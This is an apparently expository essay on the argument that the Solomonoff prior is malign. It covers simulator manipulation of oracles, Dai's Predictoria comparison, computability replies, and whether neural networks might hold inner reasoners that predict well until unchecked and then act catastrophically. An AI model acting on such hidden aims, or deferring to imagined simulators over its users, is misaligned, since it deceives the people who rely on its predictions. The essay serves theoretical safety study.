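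But the oracle considers that it may be in a simulation. Simulating only an oracle and its observations takes little compute, so there could be millions of simulated oracles facing such a decision for every real one. A natural reason to run them is to influence the real oracles, which will reason the same way and conclude that they are probably in a simulation. So the oracle estimates which civilizations run such simulations and what they value, and finds that the aliens' values are more common among them than humanity's. Simulators with the aliens' values can show the oracle an approving President if it advised giving in and a disapproving one if it advised war. The oracle therefore answers that giving in is more likely to win approval.

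Some invented figures show how slight a bias among simulators would be enough. Say that in the unsimulated world the President would approve with a probability of 90% after a war and 20% after giving in. The oracle thinks there is a 99% chance that it is in a simulation. It also thinks that 60% of simulators side with the aliens and 40% with humanity, and that each simulator always arranges the President's verdict to suit its own side. The probabilities of approval are then

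$$\text{war: } 0.01\times0.9+0.99\times0.4\approx0.41$$

$$\text{giving in: } 0.01\times0.2+0.99\times0.6\approx0.60$$

The facts about the war contribute less than one percentage point to either number. Matolcsi adds that all simulators, whatever their values, would like humanity to hand power to an AI that works out what simulators want and serves them.

### Where the Solomonoff prior comes in

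Matolcsi thinks the Solomonoff prior matters only if the universe is infinite. In that case infinitely many oracles see each outcome, and the claim that more of them are simulated than real has no meaning unless moments of experience have weights that add up to 1. The Solomonoff prior supplies these weights, giving less to universes with longer descriptions and less to moments that take longer to describe within their universe. Matolcsi finds the weighting of universes intuitive but the weighting of moments very strange. A friend who believes in it once told him that humanity must have greatly benefited its souls by creating the hottest object in the known universe, because experiences near such a conspicuous event are easier to specify and so count for more.

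With these weights, simulators benefit from living in a simple universe, whereas in the oracle story they benefited from living in a large one. A single simulation in a simply described place can also count as much as millions. Otherwise Matolcsi sees no difference between the two arguments. He therefore considers several familiar questions irrelevant, including whether civilizations can arise in very simple programs, whether they could control simple patterns there, and how the argument can work when nobody can compute the prior. If the answers are unfavorable, the simulators can live in universes like ours and run more simulations. The oracle only has to make reasonable guesses about what exists.

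This avoids much of the dispute between Cohen and Christiano. Simulators who run the oracle can show it whatever they like, so they avoid Cohen's largest penalty, the one for guessing at an output channel. But the general argument requires enough civilizations to run simulations for this purpose that the simulated cases outnumber the real ones. Matolcsi supposes millions in the story and doesn't try to estimate the actual number.

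### Probabilities and stakes

Things go wrong in the story partly because the oracle and the people it advises have different evidence. In Matolcsi's story, a poor farmer whose planet is about to pass to the aliens protests that nobody would simulate a farmer's life in detail just to influence an oracle. The oracle agrees that this would be a good argument if the farmer existed. But it has heard only one sentence from the farmer, and simulators could have produced that sentence without simulating a farmer.

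Suppose that for each unsimulated world there are a million simulations of the oracle alone and ten of the whole planet. The oracle exists in all 1,000,011 of these places, so it correctly assigns a probability of about one in a million to being outside a simulation. The farmer exists in only eleven of them, so he is also correct to put his probability at one in eleven. The milkmaid in Kosoy's story would be in the farmer's position, since simulators have no special interest in her. A belief can therefore be correct for a predictor but badly wrong for the people who rely on it.

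Matolcsi thinks the bigger mistake was to ask for a probability at all. Even an oracle that took the existence of humans for granted could reasonably suspect that somebody was simulating the whole Earth, because simulating one planet takes few resources compared with the value of influencing a universe's future. But the decision matters far more in the unsimulated world, because large parts of the universe depend on it there, while in a simulation it affects only what the simulators have set aside. People who want to do as much good as possible should therefore multiply each probability by what is at stake. If there are a million simulated decisions for each real one, and the real one has a billion times as much at stake as each simulated one, the real decision counts for a thousand times as much as all the simulated ones together.

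He therefore advises betting as if one lived in the unsimulated world, while giving a little weight to simulations whose results somebody outside takes seriously. He suspects that he is in a short simulation of someone thinking about simulations, and he gives a decent chance to seeing a message of thanks in the sky when he finishes. Yet he would turn down a $100 bet on it, because money is worthless if the simulation is about to end. His extravagant beliefs about simulators thus leave his behavior almost entirely normal. He has no good answer for selfish people, who can't discount simulations in this way. He also concedes that there are more ordinary reasons to distrust such oracles and that his argument probably has no practical importance for now.

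This seems sound as advice to a person, but it is hard to build into a predictor. *Some problems with making induction benign* considers giving more weight to predictors whose decisions influence a large part of the universe. The designers would have to know in advance which parts of the universe matter. If they overrated some region, simulators could exploit the error by building "zoo" Earths, physical planets with hidden nanobots, and giving those planets access to that region. The post expresses pessimism about getting the weighting right before the learner can do induction, and reports that Christiano was also pessimistic.

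The commenter who found belief in the copies rational replied that nobody needs to write the weighting by hand, because an agent with the correct utility function (a numerical measure of how good each outcome is) would automatically act as its most influential copy should. But the commenter also saw that if the agent learns its utility function by watching a human teacher, simulators who can corrupt its predictions about the teacher can also corrupt the utility function. So weighing the stakes protects only an agent whose values are already secure.

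### Two descriptions of one planet

Wei Dai's comparison of Predictoria and Adversaria, which Wyeth quotes in full, is the most explicit attempt to show that simulations would outweigh the original. Write $K(a)$ for the length in bits of the shortest program that produces $a$, and $K(a\mid b)$ for the length when the program gets $b$ for free. Let $P$ be the laws that both universes share, $I_P$ and $I_A$ their starting conditions, $R_P$ a pointer to the real planet in Predictoria and $R_S$ a pointer to one simulation in Adversaria. The two lengths are

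$$L_{\text{real}}=K(P)+K(I_P\mid P)+K(R_P\mid P,I_P)$$

$$L_{\text{sim}}=K(P)+K(I_A\mid P)+K(R_S\mid P,I_A)$$

The laws cancel, so the comparison depends on the starting conditions and the pointers. Adversaria's starting conditions needn't be longer than Predictoria's, because its simulators develop on their own. The pointers are about equal in length if a simulation is as easy to pick out as a planet. Dai therefore makes each simulation a full-scale physical reconstruction of Predictoria, with hidden nanobots that can influence crucial events. A simulation in a computer's memory would also need a rule for reading the learner's observations out of that memory.

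Suppose each universe contains $2^{80}$ equally accessible planets, so that a pointer to any one of them takes 80 bits. Adversaria's trillion reconstructions, about $2^{40}$ of them, together get $2^{40}\times2^{-80}=2^{-40}$ of their universe's weight, while the real planet gets $2^{-80}$ of its own, which gives the simulations their 40-bit lead. If only one civilization in a thousand runs such simulations, the lead shrinks to 30 bits. If reading a simulation's contents takes 50 bits more than reading a planet's, the lead disappears. The weights of all the places in one universe can't add up to more than 1, so copying can never gain more than the 80 bits of the original pointer, and it gains that much only if simulations fill nearly all of Adversaria.

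Dai concludes from the comparison that people in Predictoria should constantly expect departures from their known physics. The departures might go in many directions because there are many simulators, but people there would have strong reasons to study the distribution before assuming that the departures cancel out. Dai offered this in defense of Christiano's argument, but it supports the opposite view at least as well, because every reconstruction is a physical planet with a learner on it, and a learner there who predicts a departure will be right.

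When Adversaria has different physics, its description no longer cancels. Wyeth at first rejected the argument for this reason, since the simulators' hypothesis seemed to need everything in the true one, including a pointer to the planet, plus a second universe. He now accepts that Adversaria makes the pointer shorter, because simulators care only about decision makers. If $A$ is a full description of Adversaria and $R$ is the pointer to the learner, the simulators' hypothesis has the shorter description when $K(A)+K(R\mid A)$ is less than $K(R)$.

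Wyeth also gives a reason why they can't be far ahead. Intelligent life fills Adversaria, so a description of Adversaria makes intelligence easy to specify, and intelligence makes the learner's planet easy to find. An honest hypothesis can use the same shortcut. It can describe Adversaria, take its inhabitants as an example of what to look for, and then search the real Predictoria for something similar. In symbols,

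$$K(R)\le K(A)+K(R\mid A)+c$$

where $c$ is the length of the code for carrying out that search. The simulators' lead from knowing where to point is therefore at most $c$ bits. This is close to Cohen's direct program, with Adversaria doing the job of a definition. Nobody has calculated $c$, and the limit doesn't apply to whatever simulators gain by making many copies, but a lead of hundreds of bits would require the search code to be hundreds of bits long.

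### Surprise at being a predictor

In April 2025 Wyeth announced that he had partly changed his mind after talking with several researchers at an agent foundations conference at Carnegie Mellon University. He credits Sam Eisenstat in particular with an explanation that he finally understood. It starts from the point, mentioned earlier, that the prior doesn't take into account whether the data reach a thinking machine. People know that this matters, because anything that draws conclusions about our universe is part of it and has to run on a brain or a computer somewhere in it.

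A learner that ignores the fact that it is a predictor gives the simulators too much weight. Suppose, with invented figures, that it takes 60 bits to specify that the data reach a predictor's sensors and not some arbitrary lump of matter, and 50 bits to specify Adversaria. The true hypothesis needs the 60 bits, but the simulator hypothesis doesn't, because the simulators target only predictors. This puts the simulator hypothesis 10 bits ahead. If the learner instead takes it as given that it is a predictor, the true hypothesis no longer needs the 60 bits, and the simulator hypothesis is 50 bits behind. The laws of physics and the observations are the same in both cases, so a learner could believe in simulators just because it didn't take into account something it should have known all along.

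Wyeth compares this to an argument someone might make to a follower of Descartes, who believes the mind is separate from the physical world. The argument is that you were unlikely to be a thinking being rather than a rock, so perhaps a thinking being made the universe and takes a personal interest in you, in which case you should find out what He wants. Wyeth had assumed that Solomonoff induction would give such reasoning little weight because it favors simple explanations. He now thinks it would give the reasoning more weight than people do.

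Wyeth also notices that the surprise makes some sense. No computer in our universe can run Solomonoff induction, so a true Solomonoff inductor would have reason to be surprised to find itself inside a robot. The error arises when people adopt its probabilities for a machine that does run in the world. Any such machine must use an approximation, and he isn't sure whether the malign-prior argument applies to approximations. Although he has changed his mind, he still sees the obstacles for Adversaria already described, and claims only that the argument has no obvious logical flaw.

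Eisenstat's explanation seriously weakens the claim that the Solomonoff prior is right about simulators, but it doesn't weaken the same claim about Matolcsi's oracle. The oracle knows that it is a machine making predictions, and it believes in simulators because it thinks they run most machines like it. *Some problems with making induction benign* describes the same threat to an inductor that expects to be running somewhere in the world. Alien civilizations could guess the data that humans will give their inductor, then run many inductors of their own on the same data followed by a manipulative message. If they guess well, most inductors that have seen those data will see the message next, so the humans' inductor will predict it. With zoo Earths, the prediction would be true on most physical planets that looked like ours.

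### Refusing to be influenced

If simulators have power only because learners respond to them, a learner might do better not to respond. A commenter under Wyeth's post suggests for this reason that malign priors are mainly a problem of decision theory, the study of how agents should choose. Simulators will copy a learner's observations only if they expect to gain influence by doing so. A learner that would never respond gives them no influence, so they have no reason to run the simulation, and the learner has no reason to believe it is in one.

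The commenter has in mind decision theories on which an agent treats its choice as settling what anyone who models it will predict. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor puts a large sum in a closed box only if it foresees that the player will take that box alone and leave a second box with a smaller sum. An agent of this kind takes the one box, and thinks it very unlikely that the predictor foresaw anything else. In the same way, let $q$ be the real world, $q_M$ a world in which simulators produce all of the learner's observations $O$ in order to influence it, and $N$ the supposition that the learner's reasoning takes no account of them. The commenter claims that

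$$p(q_M\mid O,N)=0<p(q\mid O,N)$$

even if $q_M$ is the more probable of the two without $N$.

Another commenter objects that every decision theory needs a picture of the situation to choose an action, and that this picture comes from the prior. Malign hypotheses don't look malign to the agent that holds them, because they are its beliefs about the world. An agent can't choose independently of its beliefs because it suspects they are malign, since that suspicion would also be a belief. The commenter gives the example of an agent whose world model, whose workings it can't inspect, suddenly predicts that nearly every available action will lead to disaster. It is not clear what supposing $N$ would mean for such an agent, and the proponent admitted that nobody has yet formalized the theory that was supposed to explain this.

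The objection is decisive against a learner of that kind. Refusing works as a deterrent only if the learner's model represents the simulators as people who decide whether to act by considering how the learner would respond. If the model predicts disaster without representing any reason for it, the learner has no one to deter. Solomonoff induction by itself cannot use a supposition like $N$, since it only adds up the weights of programs that fit the data. With a pure predictor such as Matolcsi's oracle, the users make the choices, and they see only a number. But the proposal is still relevant to whether simulators would attack at all. Christiano had already conceded to Cohen that they have a motive only if they expect the learner's conclusions to match their choices, and a civilization known for ignoring such influence would be a poor target.

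Matolcsi recommends weighing the stakes, but a similar objection applies, because the learner's estimate of the stakes also comes from its world model. A hypothesis with 40 bits less weight than its rival will still outweigh it in the decision by a factor of about a thousand if its stakes are a quadrillion times larger. Matolcsi accepts that simulators in a huge universe could offer huge rewards, and answers that a decision made by the inhabitants of that universe would matter even more. This is a reasonable way to compare real stakes, but it doesn't stop a learner from believing in stakes that don't exist.

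### What "correct" could mean

Until the time when the simulators would interfere, no observation can show which belief is correct. After that it is easy to tell, but if a learner in the unsimulated world wrongly predicted an intervention, its users have already acted on the prediction.

Before the event, a prediction could still be correct in the sense that it comes true for most learners with the same observations. In a finite world, whether it does is a matter of fact, and a prior can be wrong about it. Matolcsi's oracle and Dai's reconstructions both rely on counting learners this way. Christiano's original attack doesn't, because his simulators write a string of bits into an output channel and don't have to run a learner that receives it. The malign hypotheses could then hold nearly all the weight even if hardly any learners were in the situation they describe, so the weight wouldn't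 indicate how often the prediction comes true.

In an infinite world, counting observers requires a choice of weights. If the Solomonoff prior provides the weights, its predictions are correct by definition, and saying that believing in simulators would be correct means only that the prior favors them. Whether it does also depends on the universal machine. Sterkenburg points out that two such priors can disagree about a sequence by any ratio, so simulators could dominate on one machine and be negligible on another. They would get the most weight on machines that happen to give their own physics a short description, which is hardly evidence that they exist.

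Still, people can have reasons for endorsing one prior over another. They can reject a prior that ignores something they know, as Eisenstat does in pointing out that every predictor is part of the world it predicts. This is a reason to reject belief in simulators if that belief depends on a learner's surprise at being a predictor. But if the learner has good grounds for thinking that most predictors with its observations are in simulations, Wyeth's old view is right about the belief, though not about whether people should act on it. Nobody has yet produced such grounds, because they would require knowing how many civilizations run these simulations and how many each one runs.

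## The reply that computable predictors are not exposed

No computer can calculate the Solomonoff prior, so any predictor that people build must use something else. Christiano had said that the connection between his argument and real algorithms was unclear. In August 2024 the forum writer nostalgebraist went further, saying that the argument itself fails because it requires simulators, who live inside computer programs, to find and study learners who use the prior.

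### Whom the simulators could be studying

nostalgebraist asks what sort of universe such a learner could live in. If the learner really uses the Solomonoff prior, the universe must contain a hypercomputer, a device that does what no ordinary computer can, and no program can simulate one. If the universe is computable, the learner must be using a substitute for the prior. The simulators can study the substitute, but what they do affects the weights in the true prior, and nobody has shown that it affects the substitute in the same way.

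Charlie Steiner had already suggested how simulators might deceive the owner of a hypercomputer, in an August 2022 post that LessWrong lists on its *Malign Prior Arguments* page as "The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal." An ordinary program can simulate the hypercomputer's universe up to the first question anyone asks the device. By then the simulators know which observations the learner will supply, which is all they need to send a false answer. To continue past the first answer, they can simulate what would follow from each possible one. This halves their program's weight for each bit of the answer, but honest programs lose just as much weight because they can't predict the device's output either. So a learner isn't safe just because no program can calculate its prior.

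The remaining case is learners in computable universes, which matters more in practice because we have no hypercomputers. One commenter pointed out that a single program can approximate the Solomonoff prior from below, getting closer forever. nostalgebraist replied that nobody running it could tell how close it had come. Sterkenburg shows that the difficulty is worse for predictions. They are ratios of these probabilities, so a later approximation can be less accurate than an earlier one. The user has to stop somewhere, and if a computable rule determines when, the resulting predictor no longer learns every computable pattern.

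### A universe that falls behind itself

Suppose the simulators study a computable learner that runs many programs, including the one that generates the simulators' universe. Their computer then simulates the learner's universe, in which the learner runs a copy of the simulators' universe, and so on. At every level, most of the computation is spent on things that don't matter to the simulators, such as distant galaxies and the learner's other programs. Each copy therefore runs more slowly than the universe that contains it.

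Suppose the copy runs at a thousandth of the speed of the simulators' universe. When their universe is ten billion years old, the copy is ten million years old. If the simulators then see the learner's procedure read a bit from the copy's output channel, the corresponding event in their own universe happened almost ten billion years ago, and they can't change it. They can never use the copy to find out what they are about to do.

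nostalgebraist saw a possible way out, which is for the simulators to reason ahead of the slow simulation. They could find the channel this way, since a place that the procedure has read once is probably one it will read again. Choosing what to write there is harder. They would have to forecast events in the learner's world, probably over an extremely long period, to know which prediction would serve them. This makes the attack more expensive, but it doesn't make it impossible.

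### Simple universes are slow

nostalgebraist also doubts that a practical learner would run the simulators' program at all. It is tempting to think of a practical method as Solomonoff induction plus some random error, but the differences all lean the same way. A procedure that has to answer in finite time must drop programs that run for too long. A sensible designer might go further and prefer fast programs from the start, so that the ones the procedure never gets to are mostly ones that had little weight anyway. A program that simulates an entire universe and waits for life to evolve is a very slow way to predict anything.

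The simulators can't avoid this by choosing a different target. They want learners who will use their predictor, and people use predictors that give good answers with a reasonable amount of computation. nostalgebraist concludes that simulators can influence the Solomonoff prior, which they can't reason about well enough to benefit, but not the practical predictors they can reason about.

Another commenter's example shows that this protection depends on how much the learner can compute. A civilization sends a rocket to the center of its universe and leaves a plaque there, in case anybody outside reads that spot. If people on Earth approximate the Solomonoff prior, the plaque doesn't affect their predictions, because they can't run that universe's program for long enough. Somebody in a universe with vastly more computing power could, and the plaque would influence their predictions.

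### Predicting a process without running it

In nostalgebraist's view, both obstacles involve one candidate in a search, the simulators, trying to steer the whole search. If a candidate were powerful enough to predict what the search would do, one could delete the other candidates and just consult that one. The attack therefore needs a gap between the power required to use a prior and the power required to understand it well enough to exploit it.

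A commenter replied that gaps of this kind are everywhere, because algorithms that solve the same problem differ enormously in efficiency. The commenter gave the example of a government that recruits ten experts to advise it on a decision. One of them can gain influence by guessing which signs of reliability the officials will look for and where the other nine are weak, without having to build a second government and clone the other nine. Somebody objected that the other nine can make the same guesses, so the expert has to reason about their reasoning as well. The commenter agreed that this makes it a game, but said that some people play games better than others.

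Another participant gave a geometrical example. Several people have to find the volume of a pyramid, and each knows different facts about it, such as its height or the areas of its faces. Anyone good at geometry can work out who has enough information to calculate the volume exactly and who can only set limits on it. This doesn't require modeling anyone's thoughts, as long as all the people involved are good at geometry.

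These examples show that something can steer a search without running it, but they don't show that the simulators would be part of the search. The expert already takes part, whereas the simulators can have no influence unless their universe fits within the learner's available computing power. The commenter partly agreed, accepting that the problem wouldn't arise if a predictor made the best possible use of its computing power, because no hypothesis inside it could do better. But the algorithms people build are seldom that good, so a hypothesis could still do better by containing a more efficient reasoner. Such a reasoner would be a fairly compact program rather than a civilization that evolved in a simulated universe.

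### When an idealization fails

The same commenter defended reasoning about the ideal case. Simulators would try to approximate the Solomonoff prior as well as they could, so a theorist can assume they do it well, work out what follows, and correct for the important differences later. Computer scientists do something similar when they analyze an algorithm's running time on the worst possible input. The result is sometimes far too pessimistic, but usually for an identifiable reason, and with experience they learn to allow for it.

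nostalgebraist answered with an idea from physics. Physicists often split a hard problem into an easy one and a small extra term of size $\varepsilon$, and solve the easy one first. Usually a tiny $\varepsilon$ makes a tiny difference. In a singular perturbation problem, the solution with $\varepsilon$ at zero is qualitatively different from the solution at any other value. A simple algebraic example is

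$$\varepsilon x^2+x-1=0$$

With $\varepsilon=0$ the only solution is $x=1$. With $\varepsilon=0.001$ there is a second solution near $x=-1001$, and making $\varepsilon$ smaller moves it further away. nostalgebraist's example is the boundary layer, the thin layer of air next to an airplane's wing. It takes up hardly any space, but no one can predict the forces on the wing correctly without accounting for it.

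The malign-prior argument might be singular because it refers to itself. If the programs in the prior could use the prior exactly, there would be only one prior to consider, the same at every level. If they can only approximate it, the programs inside their approximation have to use a coarser one, and so on at each level below. The result at the top level depends on the whole series of approximations, and the errors might grow from one level to the next. nostalgebraist also denies that the first error is small, since a program can't approximate something uncomputable arbitrarily closely. Assuming that the programs have access to the true prior doesn't help, because a weighted average of programs with that ability would no longer be the Solomonoff prior.

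The commenter thought this was the right question but expected a different answer. Crude models of the deeper levels often work well. A chess program has to model what its opponent thinks it will do, and what it will do in response, yet it can play well while treating all the later moves as random. Christiano had worked on reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that can consult them. They avoid contradictions by sometimes answering at random.

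Another commenter doubted that simulators could use such a device to send a message. They argued that a universe that learns its own future can do the opposite, like a time traveler who kills his grandfather, and the only consistent answer may then be a coin toss. After enough rounds, the message would be noise. The first commenter replied that if only two of $2^{100}$ possible actions are consistent, learning that the action is one of those two provides 99 bits of information. The second commenter conceded that predictions can sometimes be informative even when the actions depend on them, but wanted a mathematical model. Nobody supplied one, so it remains open whether the problem is singular.

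We can't assume that a predictor modeled on the Solomonoff prior shares all of the prior's properties. Defenders of Solomonoff induction often answer the complaint that the choice of universal machine is arbitrary by saying that different Solomonoff priors converge as data accumulate. They answer the complaint that the prior is uncomputable by pointing to computable approximations. Sven Neth argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) that these answers conflict, because the approximations need not converge.

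Sterkenburg goes further and shows that for any computable prediction method, even one that always expects the next bit to be 0, one can choose a universal machine and finite limits on computation so that the method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction. The fact that a predictor counts as an approximation is therefore no evidence about whether it gives weight to simulators. This weakens Christiano's case for worrying about practical predictors, but it doesn't show that any particular predictor is safe.

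Being computable even makes a predictor easier to exploit in one respect. Anyone with enough computing power can run it to find out exactly what it will predict, then defeat it by always producing the bit to which it assigns the lower probability. Sterkenburg uses this strategy to prove that no computable method can learn every computable sequence. Nobody in a computable universe can defeat a true Solomonoff inductor this way.

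### Induction with cut-offs

We can make these questions more definite by choosing a computable version of Solomonoff induction and asking what remains of the attack. A commenter under *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* proposes giving equal weight to all programs of some length $N$ that finish within a running time $T$. Lucius Bushnaq's *From SLT to AIT* (2025) formally defines such a scheme, with a machine that halts when it runs out of time or memory.

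The scheme still favors simple hypotheses, although every program has the same weight. Suppose that $N$ is 1,000 and that a prediction rule needs only 20 bits. Any 980 bits can follow those 20 without changing what the program does, so $2^{980}$ of the $2^{1000}$ programs implement the rule. Together they have a share of $2^{-20}$, the weight that the Solomonoff prior gives to a 20-bit program. A weaker form of the familiar guarantee also holds. The learner's total loss exceeds that of any program within the limits by at most the length of that program's shortest version. The guarantee is useful only if some program within the limits predicts well. *From SLT to AIT* notes that people predict a lot of real data well with a feasible amount of computation, and offers no firm explanation of why.

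Cut-off induction is computable but impractical, because even at $N=100$ there are about $10^{30}$ programs to try. The commenter uses it mainly as a mental model of advanced AI.

Another commenter objected that a time limit will usually exclude our own universe. Steiner's post puts the number of electrons on Earth at about $10^{51}$. A computer doing $10^{18}$ operations a second would take $10^{33}$ seconds to update each of them once, which is more than a quadrillion times the age of the universe. Any realistic $T$ therefore excludes the malign hypotheses that simulate universes. It also excludes the true hypothesis, if that hypothesis predicts a camera's data by simulating the universe that contains the camera. Both weights in the advantage ratio $\varepsilon/\delta$ are then zero, so the ratio no longer describes the danger. The danger depends instead on how the remaining programs compare,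 all of which predict by approximation.

The proponent was content with that, because scientists outside particle physics work almost entirely with approximations, and a predictor that does the same can still be a good one. The objector replied that scientists judge a theory by how simple it is, and don't count the approximations they use to get results from it. If a learner picks programs only because they predict well and run quickly, nothing guarantees that those programs describe reality, that they will work in new situations, or that they have no goals of their own. The objector thought the learner's search might well find another general induction algorithm, one that was more efficient and had a better prior.

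The proponent doubted this, since a program that contains a general learner and has to discover a rule will almost never be the shortest way to implement that rule. A calculation with invented lengths shows when the general learner could still win. In this example, a specialized program that predicts the data well takes 10,000 bits, and a general learner takes 2,000. If the learner's prior gives the specialized rule a weight of $2^{-10{,}000}$, the learner may lose up to 10,000 bits while it learns the rule, for a total of 12,000, which puts the specialized program ahead. But if the learner's prior suits the world better and gives the rule a weight of $2^{-5{,}000}$, its total is at most 7,000 bits, and it wins by at least 3,000. It also has to learn the rule within the time $T$.

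So an inner learner needs a better prior than the outer one, and nobody in the exchange gave reasons to expect a particular learner to contain an inner learner with such a prior. A better prior doesn't make the inner learner hostile, but the objector's concern is that selection wouldn't remove a hostile one. The proponent relied on the limit on total loss, but a program can stay within that limit while making a few well-timed false predictions.

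### Why Steiner thinks it is not a big deal

Steiner had expected the Solomonoff prior to be benign, because there seemed to be too few simple universes to manipulate all the complicated ones, but rough estimates changed his mind. Someone who lives for 80 years and takes in $10^7$ bits a second accumulates about $10^{16}$ bits of observations. Describing the Earth directly would take around $10^{51}$ bits, far more than the data it has to explain, so the honest hypothesis should simulate the whole universe instead. Steiner guesses that the laws and starting conditions might take only a few hundred bits, and a description of a simple computer less than a few thousand. The rest of the hypothesis has to single out this observer from all similar ones, including those in other branches of quantum mechanics. This could easily take $10^8$ bits, since listening to a Geiger counter for a few years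 produces that many random bits.

The fewer people use Solomonoff induction, the more of this the simulators can skip through the anthropic update. If only one person in the universe ever uses it, the simulators need hardly any bits to single out that observer and will control the answer. If everyone similar to the observer uses it too, the simulators have no advantage and the answer is probably safe. The danger returns for an observer who is easy to single out, such as the first person to find a hypercomputer and use it for a decision that will shape the universe.

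The simulators' lead looks enormous in these estimates, which leave out honest hypotheses that use the same shortcut, such as Cohen's direct program. Steiner's numbers therefore show only that the simulators would beat an honest hypothesis without the shortcut.

Steiner thinks the attack is not a big deal, because nobody has a hypercomputer. The approximations people use give no weight to things they can't simulate, and it is hard to work out by abstract reasoning what simulators would do without running their program. A commenter asked why this should be hard, when people speculate about it all the time. Steiner replied that a simple universe doesn't produce creatures with simple desires, as ours shows, and that it is even harder to tell which string of bits would satisfy those desires. But Steiner allowed for exceptions. If somebody rigged a bomb to destroy the universe whenever the hypercomputer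 printed a 1, one could reasonably expect the simulators to avoid printing a 1.

The exceptions could matter a great deal. Matolcsi's oracle and the being in Kosoy's story both act on guesses about what simulators typically want, without running any of the simulators' universes. Time limits and a preference for fast programs protect a learner that runs its hypotheses, but not one that reasons about universes too large to run and then trusts its conclusions.

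Even if such a learner can be attacked, there may be no reason for anyone to do it. nostalgebraist argued that if attackers and victims all live in computable universes and are trying to work out where they are, an attacker is spending effort to create a world in which others will deceive it in turn. They would all do better if nobody attacked, and if they all reason alike, nobody will. One commenter replied that the attack needs a victim whose predictor finds the universe it is most likely to be in and acts on the answer without checking whether somebody arranged it. The commenter thought that current AI development was not heading toward designs with a component that naive, but that some universes might be full of them. nostalgebraist largely agreed, but not with the commenter's view that sensible agents would avoid the unfiltered prior. nostalgebraist thought they might all keep using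 it and be right to trust it, since none of them would have a reason to manipulate it.

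## Whether the worry carries over to neural networks

The predictors people rely on today are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes a small change in whatever direction reduces the error on the training data. Many settings of the parameters fit the same data but disagree about new inputs, so whatever leads training to one setting over another acts as an implicit prior, even though nobody writes it down. According to the conclusion of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Christiano was arguing by 2020 that this prior, too, is likely to generalize catastrophically.

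People often conflate two claims. The first is that a network would come to contain simulators from another universe, or at least beliefs about them, and would act as they wish. The second is that training might produce an internal reasoner, a part of the network that plans toward its own aims and would predict well for as long as that served them. Such a reasoner need not have anything to do with other universes, so the second claim could easily be true even if the first is false.

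### Christiano's argument from better priors

Christiano pointed out that a network's implicit prior depends on the details of its training. It might favor the smallest parameters, the ones gradient descent finds most easily, or the ones that still work when parts of the network are randomly switched off. None of these priors leads to beliefs close to those a thoughtful person would form from the same data. One result is that networks need a great deal of data. That by itself wouldn't be a safety problem, since it would hold back AI systems with good aims and bad aims alike.

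The danger, as with cut-off induction, is that a learner with a poor prior may come to predict through an inner learner with a better one. Christiano argued that this could happen because even an agent that knew nothing about its own world could improve on a prior over random programs just by thinking. For instance, it could rule out most programs by considering only worlds that explain why it exists and in which its choices matter. Christiano expected such agents to win out on realistic data, and thought the point applied to neural networks as well as to the Solomonoff prior.

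Christiano had two worries about the result. The first is that the agent's idea of a good prediction may not extend to the questions people care about. Suppose a model learns to predict what Alice will say. It may represent her thoughts in detail to do so, but nobody can check its answers about what she is thinking, so training can only reward answers that sound right. The second is that many different aims would lead an agent to predict well for the time being, and some may be simpler to specify than the aim of predicting well. An agent with one of those aims could do something catastrophic once nobody can check its predictions. Christiano said it was unclear how serious either problem would be in practice, but he considered both huge obstacles in theory and saw a reasonable chance that they would matter.

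This argument supports the second claim much more than the first. It applies to any reasoner with a short enough description, and simulating a universe where a civilization evolves is only one way to get a good reasoner from a short program. The analogy with the Solomonoff prior is also weakest for simulated civilizations. Under that prior, a few lines of physics can produce a reasoner because the program has unlimited time for one to evolve, whereas a network has to encode the reasoner in its parameters.

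### Could a network contain simulators?

A network does a fixed amount of computation for each step of its output. One that uses a trillion parameters for each word performs roughly two trillion operations per word. A model that writes out its reasoning can take many steps, but even a billion words would take only about $2\times10^{21}$ operations. Like the time limits in cut-off induction, this rules out simulating a planet in physical detail, let alone simulating one for long enough that life evolves. Much simpler universes might produce life with less computation, but nobody has shown that any could do it in so few operations.

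Gradient descent also makes it harder for the worry to carry over. In Solomonoff induction, the simulators' program has its weight from the start and only needs to avoid mistakes to keep it. A network starts with no simulators in it, and training would have to build them through a long series of small changes, most of which reduce the error. A partly built simulation of a universe doesn't improve the network's predictions, so training would not push the network toward completing it.

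The training data also leave simulators with little to contribute. Simulators have an advantage in the Solomonoff prior because a short description can generate a detailed prediction of the learner's world, but a network has too little compute to generate predictions that way. It has to store the information it needs about Earth in a form it can use quickly, and its training data describe Earth's languages, history and science at length. Once the network has stored that information, adding simulators who would supply the same facts saves nothing.

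Together these points make it very unlikely that a network would run the simulators' universe, but they don't rule out a network believing in simulators. Kosoy's Holy One doesn't run any universes either, and Kosoy names neural networks among the learners the attack could threaten.

A commenter on Kosoy's review found it hard to imagine believing any such argument with more than 95% confidence, because one could always doubt that this was the right thing to be thinking about. Kosoy answered that people feel this way because they don't know metacosmology. If metacosmology explained the exact values of certain physical constants, and nothing else did, they might take the simulators seriously. The commenter then asked why an AI should accept the simulators' story if Kosoy, who is also a capable general reasoner, wouldn't. Kosoy replied that simulators have more reason to target a powerful AI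 than a person, so the AI and the person could both reason well and still disagree, like Matolcsi's oracle and farmer.

It is less clear that a trained network is Cartesian, as Kosoy's argument requires. A network that predicts text is scored only on its outputs, as Kosoy describes, but it could still learn that it is a program running on computers, which its training text may well mention. The commenter made a related point about people, whose bridge rules, if they have any, come from a complicated interaction between learning and experience. Programmers may have no more control over a network's bridge rules. The commenter suggested training an AI to avoid rethinking its whole picture of the world on such grounds, and to stop and ask when inclined to do so. Kosoy could imagine something like this but said it wasn't trivial.

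### A question about a machine that nobody can build

Cleo Nardo tried to make the threat to language models concrete in a December 2022 LessWrong post, "Prosaic misalignment from the Solomonoff Predictor." Nardo had at first thought that Christiano's argument had little relevance to existing kinds of AI systems.

In Nardo's story, Alice finds a box with a red button and asks a predictor whether the box makes ice cream. The predictor simulates every possible world, finds those that match everything Alice has observed, and answers with the fraction of them that contain an ice-cream maker. Unknown to Alice, her box would release hostile creatures that Nardo calls gremlins. Gremlins in some of the simulated worlds want the real Alice to press the button, so they give the simulated Alice a real ice-cream maker. Suppose 1,000 worlds match, and 100 of them would have contained ice-cream makers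 anyway. If gremlins put ice-cream makers in another 300, the predictor's answer rises from 10% to 40%. Gremlins who could break out of their simulation into the predictor's software could set the answer to 99% directly.

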